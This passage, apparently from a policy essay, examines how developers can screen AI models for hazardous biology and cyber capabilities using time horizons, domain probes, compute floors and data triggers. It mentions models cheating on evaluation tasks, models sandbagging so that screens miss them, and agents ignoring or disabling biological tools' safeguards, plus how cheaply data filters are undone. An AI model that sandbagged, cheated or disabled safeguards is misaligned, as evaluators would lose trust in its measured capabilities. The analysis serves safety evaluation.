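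Cotra wrote in March that capability levels in this range were very hard to tell apart. That month, METR noted that the results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices. By May, it was warning that its suite could not measure reliably above 16 hours.

A single horizon figure meant little for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or four and a half doublings, which is a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. The lowest figure would put the model slightly behind Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and the highest would put it far ahead of every model METR had measured.

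A fixed trigger still works despite this confusion, because GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds one, four and eight hours on any of the three counts. But the screen no longer saves work, as happened with Magic's coding trigger.

Rules that depend on the size of an improvement do much worse. Suppose a developer had promised to repeat its full assessment whenever the horizon doubled. With the lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, the developer could have argued that the model needed no new tests after Opus 4.6-level models. With the highest, it could have argued that it was several assessments behind. A company with limited access to virologists also can't use the metric to decide which of its strongest models to send them first.

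Marcus objects that the suite has run out of long enough tasks only at the 50% level, and that plenty of room remains if testers require 80% or 95% success. He is right about 80%, since Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, well within the range of the tasks. An 80% horizon could therefore help rank leading models for a while longer, if testers agreed on how to treat cheating. But as a trigger for domain tests, it would go off too late unless the company set the level lower to compensate, because an attacker who can run an agent ten times doesn't need it to succeed eight times. Reliability near 100% would also be hard to measure. METR says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

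The other remedy is to add longer tasks, as METR did in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues still say in their title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal, most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. A company that set its next trigger at 40 hours would rely on those estimates being right.

OpenAI made its first High finding in cyber in February 2026 and its first Critical finding in September. For most of that period, the leading models were at or beyond the limit of what METR could measure. A general time horizon could have shown that these models needed cyber tests, but only those tests could show whether they had reached High or Critical.

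## How can screening allow for uneven profiles?

A developer has several options between testing every model in every hazardous field and trusting one general score, and each option misses different models. The developer can lower the general score that triggers further testing, add a short test in each hazardous field, test every model above a certain size, or look at a model's training data and intended use.

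| Design | What it catches | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower general trigger | Most leading models with uneven skills | Many domain tests on harmless models | Specialist models, and weaker models with one strong skill |
| General screen plus domain probes, where either is enough | Models that score high in general or in a field with a probe | A probe run for every model, and domain tests after false alarms | Models that score low on both, and hazards without a probe |
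| Domain tests for every model above a compute floor | Every large model, however uneven | A full set of domain tests for each large model | Small, distilled and specialist models |
| Triggers based on training data or intended use | Specialist models of any size | Little, if the developer keeps good records | General models that learned the skill from ordinary text |

A *domain probe* is an easy-to-run benchmark in a hazardous field that shows whether a model needs full domain tests. METR's template for developers whose models are behind the frontier already uses such probes alongside a general threshold.

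Lowering the general score threshold for domain testing helps only to the extent that the general score is related to the hazard. With a correlation of 0.8, sending the top quarter of models to domain tests missed 14% of the hazardous ones. If the general score were unrelated to the hazard, the same screen would miss 75%.

### Adding a domain probe

Suppose a developer keeps the strict general screen from the earlier illustration, which misses 44% of hazardous models, and adds a biology probe that misses 10%. A model gets full domain tests if either one flags it. If the two tests err independently, the share of hazardous models that escape both is

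0.44 × 0.10 = 0.044, or 4.4%.

To compare the costs, we also need a false-alarm rate for the probe. In the table, we assume that the probe wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, and we use the same 200 models as before, of which 20 are hazardous.

| Screen | Domain tests needed | Hazardous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| General score, top 10% | 20 | 8.8 |
| General score, top 25% | 50 | 2.8 |
| General score, top 50% | 100 | 0.3 |
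| Probe alone | 36 | 2.0 |
| General score, top 10%, or probe | 45 | 0.9 |

Together, the probe and the general screen require slightly fewer domain tests than a general screen at the top 25% and miss about a third as many hazardous models. Most of the improvement comes from the probe. Adding the general screen to it requires nine more domain tests and catches about one more hazardous model.

These results depend on the probe being as accurate as the example assumes. No published study seems to have measured how often a real biology probe misses a model that full domain tests would flag.

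### When both tests fail together

Errors on the two tests probably aren't independent, because the same team usually runs both with the same software and token limit. A poor setup will make the model look weak on both. A model could also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call *sandbagging*, and it would have the same reason to do so on each test.

Suppose one of these problems makes both tests miss the same 5% of hazardous models. Suppose also that the general screen still misses 44% overall and the probe 10%, and that their remaining errors are independent. Together, the tests then miss that 5% plus about 2% of the other hazardous models, so the combined miss rate rises from 4.4% to about 7%.

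However closely the errors are linked, the pair can't miss more often than the probe alone, whose miss rate here is 10%. But careless elicitation could also push that rate well above 10%, and the calculation doesn't account for this.

Developers can make the errors less alike by having a different team, or an outside organization, run the probe. The Frontier Model Forum also advises them to check whether a low score comes from refusals or sandbagging, and some developers keep a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions for this purpose. The Forum also says that an unexpectedly low score may call for more thorough testing. This rule is useful for screening because a model that needed far more computing than its predecessor but scores lower on everything is suspicious.

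### What false alarms cost

An unnecessary domain test is a small expense for a large company but a greater burden for a small developer, which may have no virologists, no secure computers and only one product to release.

A company that ran separate probes for biology, chemistry and cyber on five harmless models a year would have 15 chances of a false alarm. If each probe wrongly flags 10% of harmless models and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. The company should expect an average of 1.5 false alarms a year, which would take up about 15 working days if each domain test takes ten.

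The company could run a second probe and order domain tests only if both flag the model. This would reduce false alarms from 10% to 1%, but if the second probe also misses 10% of hazardous models, the share missed would rise to 19%. Adding questions to the probe is safer because it reduces both false alarms and misses that occur by chance. The Forum says developers may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first results approach a level of concern. A company that has only lightly modified another developer's model could also save work by starting from that developer's domain tests, if they are public.

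### Testing every large model

A compute floor avoids the problem of shared errors, because training compute doesn't depend on how well anyone elicits the model, and the model can't hide it. Any model above the floor gets domain tests, even if its general scores are poor. A floor set below the compute used to train Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 would have led to domain tests for both, without anyone having to choose the right time horizon.

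If domain tests take ten working days per model, a company with five models above the floor would spend 50 working days a year on them. The tests wouldn't need to include an uplift study each time. The Forum suggests that researchers might run such studies periodically to estimate the risk from AI models in general, then apply the results to representative models.

A floor below which models skip screening can miss specialist skill that developers put into a small model through distillation or fine-tuning. The floor therefore needs an exception so that specialist models, especially those trained on biological sequences, are still screened.

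### Models with no general agency at all

Biological models are the extreme case of an uneven profile. A *protein language model* learns by predicting hidden parts of protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns by predicting text. It can then estimate how a mutation would affect a protein, which helps people design medicines but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The model can't hold a conversation, write a plan or run a command. It would fail every task in METR's suite, so no general trigger would select it, however low the level.

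According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, an earlier assessment with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 13 of 57 leading biological tools "Red" (high concern). The rating reflects a tool's potential for misuse and doesn't show that anyone could easily cause harm with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that someone still has to make and test an AI-generated design, and that many designs may not work.

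These tools are also hard to use, because a person has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret the output. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that a general AI agent could do more and more of this work, and cites early tests in which agents could already choose and operate some of the tools. It also cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore or disable a tool's built-in safeguards.

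An agent with modest knowledge of biology and a biological model that cannot act on its own could each pass a separate screen and still be dangerous together. The Forum therefore wants developers to test them in combination. General agentic competence matters in these tests because the agent has to do the work that connects the tools.

### The American threshold and what replaced it

US Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, set a separate compute threshold for reporting biological models. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Both thresholds were provisional, to be used until the Commerce Department defined its own conditions. Companies also had to report the results of certain safety tests, including tests related to biological weapons.

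The order has since been revoked, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct. No federal law has put a similar duty on developers of biological models. The Congressional Research Service describes two newer policies that mostly regulate other parts of the process:

- A July 2026 policy restricts high-risk biological research, but it doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless an "entity of concern", such as certain countries, is involved.
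- A policy of 5 November 2026 requires anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the sequence. The duties fall on suppliers and customers, and not necessarily on AI developers.

Screening DNA orders has a clear advantage over screening models because it applies to a dangerous design whether the buyer got it from a chatbot, a protein model or a textbook. But it doesn't reveal which models can produce such designs.

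European rules have a different gap. Tech Policy Press reports that the EU's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Some biological models exceed the compute threshold but don't meet the second condition, so they seem to fall outside the rules for general-purpose models, even though biological risks are among the law's concerns.

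Some capable models were trained with too little compute to reach even the lower American threshold. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes protein models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on about 315 billion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training the largest took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one eighteenth of the threshold.

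Size is also an unreliable guide to what biological models can do. In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 66 models trained on DNA or RNA sequences and found that the variety of species in the training data mattered more than the number of parameters. When they trained a small version of one model on more varied data, it outperformed the much larger original by 67.5%. Models that generate sequences didn't reliably produce biologically valid output even when their statistical predictions were good, so their developers shouldn't rely on perplexity, which measures those predictions, as an early warning.

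### Triggers based on data or purpose

If data matters more than size, it makes sense to base the trigger for screening on data. In 2024, researchers writing in *Science* called on governments to evaluate models before release if they were trained on large amounts of biological data or on especially sensitive data (Axios, *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, 2024). A developer can apply such a rule before training begins, and it would cover specialist models of any size.

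Developers of biological models already leave viral sequences out of training data to limit risk. Maiwald and colleagues tested this by training some models with viral proteins and others without. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well on other proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. But the protection varied between viruses. In the largest model, most of the decline in predicting the effects of viral mutations was in one family of viruses.

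The filter was also cheap to undo, since further training on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time. A person would still need suitable data and enough skill to train the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an earlier study in which researchers bypassed a similar filter on another biological model.

A data trigger can therefore clear a model correctly, but that clearance can be out of date soon after outsiders download the model. A rule based on the amount of fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily help. Microsoft's framework automatically covers a fine-tuned model only if the additional training used more than a third of the original computing, and in Maiwald and colleagues' most compute-intensive case it used less than 0.5%.

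Data triggers also miss general models. o3 outscored most virologists on their own specialties, but there is no evidence that OpenAI built it as a virology model, so a trigger for unusual amounts of biological data would probably have missed it.

Intended use is even easier to check, and a chatbot sold to laboratory scientists clearly needs a biology test. But a harmless purpose shouldn't exempt a model, because misuse is by definition not the intended use. Purpose is a better basis for deciding who gets access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes checking that users are legitimate, with checks that depend on the tool's level of risk. Restricting access can also make screening harder, however. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders may find it harder to see what a restricted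 model can do.

### What a good domain probe needs

For general language models, a domain probe is the most direct way to detect a strength that the general score hides. In a 2025 call for proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy preferred dangerous-capability tests that measure a specific danger, such as cyberattacks, to tests that measure a general precursor, such as programming. It also wanted tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more.

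Those criteria are partly wrong for a probe. Tasks that take days are expensive to run, and a probe only has to identify models that might be dangerous. The domain tests that follow have to show whether they are. A probe can still work when the best models score close to 100%, if the score that triggers domain tests is much lower. But a probe without headroom can't show whether the next model is better. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) still has plenty of headroom, while WMDP has much less.

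Expert scores help developers set the trigger level, but the level should be below the expert average. Virologists average about 22% on VCT's 322 questions. A model with a true score of 22% would score below that about half the time by chance. Its score would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a trigger at 17% would catch it in nearly every run. Novice scores are also useful because they show how much a model could add to what a beginner already knows.

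The trigger for biology should probably be more cautious than the one for cyber. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological capability is harder to observe and measure than cyber capability, and that cyber had a better-defined threshold for danger.

A probe should also cover the steps that matter in a realistic attack. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, support benchmarks built from the structure of the task a person would have to complete. The developer should look at the highest result across the steps as well as the average, because a model that helps with only one step may supply what an attacker lacks. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that a model that fails a test of a single obstacle, such as thinking up a new threat, may still help in some other way. Two models with different strengths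 may also together overcome obstacles that neither could alone.

Even a quick probe needs a few short agentic tasks as well as questions. Questions suit the case where a person asks a model for advice, but a model that knows little biology might do much better with a search engine and biological software, which agentic tasks would help to detect. VCT meets most of these criteria but has no agentic tasks.

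Finally, the questions have to stay out of training data, so the owners of a private test can't give it to everyone. This is a problem for small developers, but a trusted outside organization could run the test for them.

### Time horizons and profiles as supplements

Testers can extend the trend in a time horizon measured in one hazardous field, which they can't do with a percentage score. Suppose a developer wants to be ready for models with an 80% cyber horizon of eight hours. AISI's figure for the leading models was two hours under its usual token limit. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the developer would expect to have about nine months. But with AISI's higher token limit, the horizon was already about 14 hours. The forecast is only useful if the developer tests the model with as much computing as an attacker would be willing to buy.

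Domain-specific time horizons suit cybersecurity best, because the model can do much of the work and testers can time people on similar tasks. In biology, percentage scores are still the safer measure.

Published capability profiles would help people who didn't build the model. Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both a model's general level and its peaks, because anyone who follows only the general level could be surprised by a sudden strength. A profile's usefulness depends heavily on its categories. A profile of ten or twenty broad mental abilities is easy to read, but it would hide virology within general knowledge. A profile of practical skills could show virology separately but might need hundreds of entries, since one US database of jobs lists 232 work activities.

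A short list of a model's scores in hazardous fields, each compared with specialists' scores, would be more useful for screening than a single jaggedness index. A company planning to fine-tune someone else's model could use the list to decide which domain tests to run first. But attackers could also use it to choose a model, so developers might share detailed biology scores only with evaluators and other companies.

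### Hazards nobody has listed

The best reason to keep a general metric is that domain probes find only the dangers somebody has thought of. A developer could use the metric without letting a low score exempt any model from domain tests. A large rise in the score would instead prompt an open-ended search for other dangers by outside experts. For example, a developer could start such a search whenever its best model gained five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a leading developer would do this about every four months.

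A rise in a model's general score shouldn't be the only reason to search for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum says a new kind of ability, such as using a computer or helping with laboratory work in a new medium, may need separate assessment even if the model scores below the frontier on general benchmarks. When experts find a new danger, the developer can write a probe for it and run that probe on older and smaller models too.

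Open-ended searches have no pass mark, and one that finds nothing may only mean that the experts looked in the wrong place. Experts would also rarely examine a generally weak model with one unlisted dangerous skill, since nothing would draw their attention to it. People might discover that skill only after release, and the developer could not withdraw the model if people had already downloaded it.
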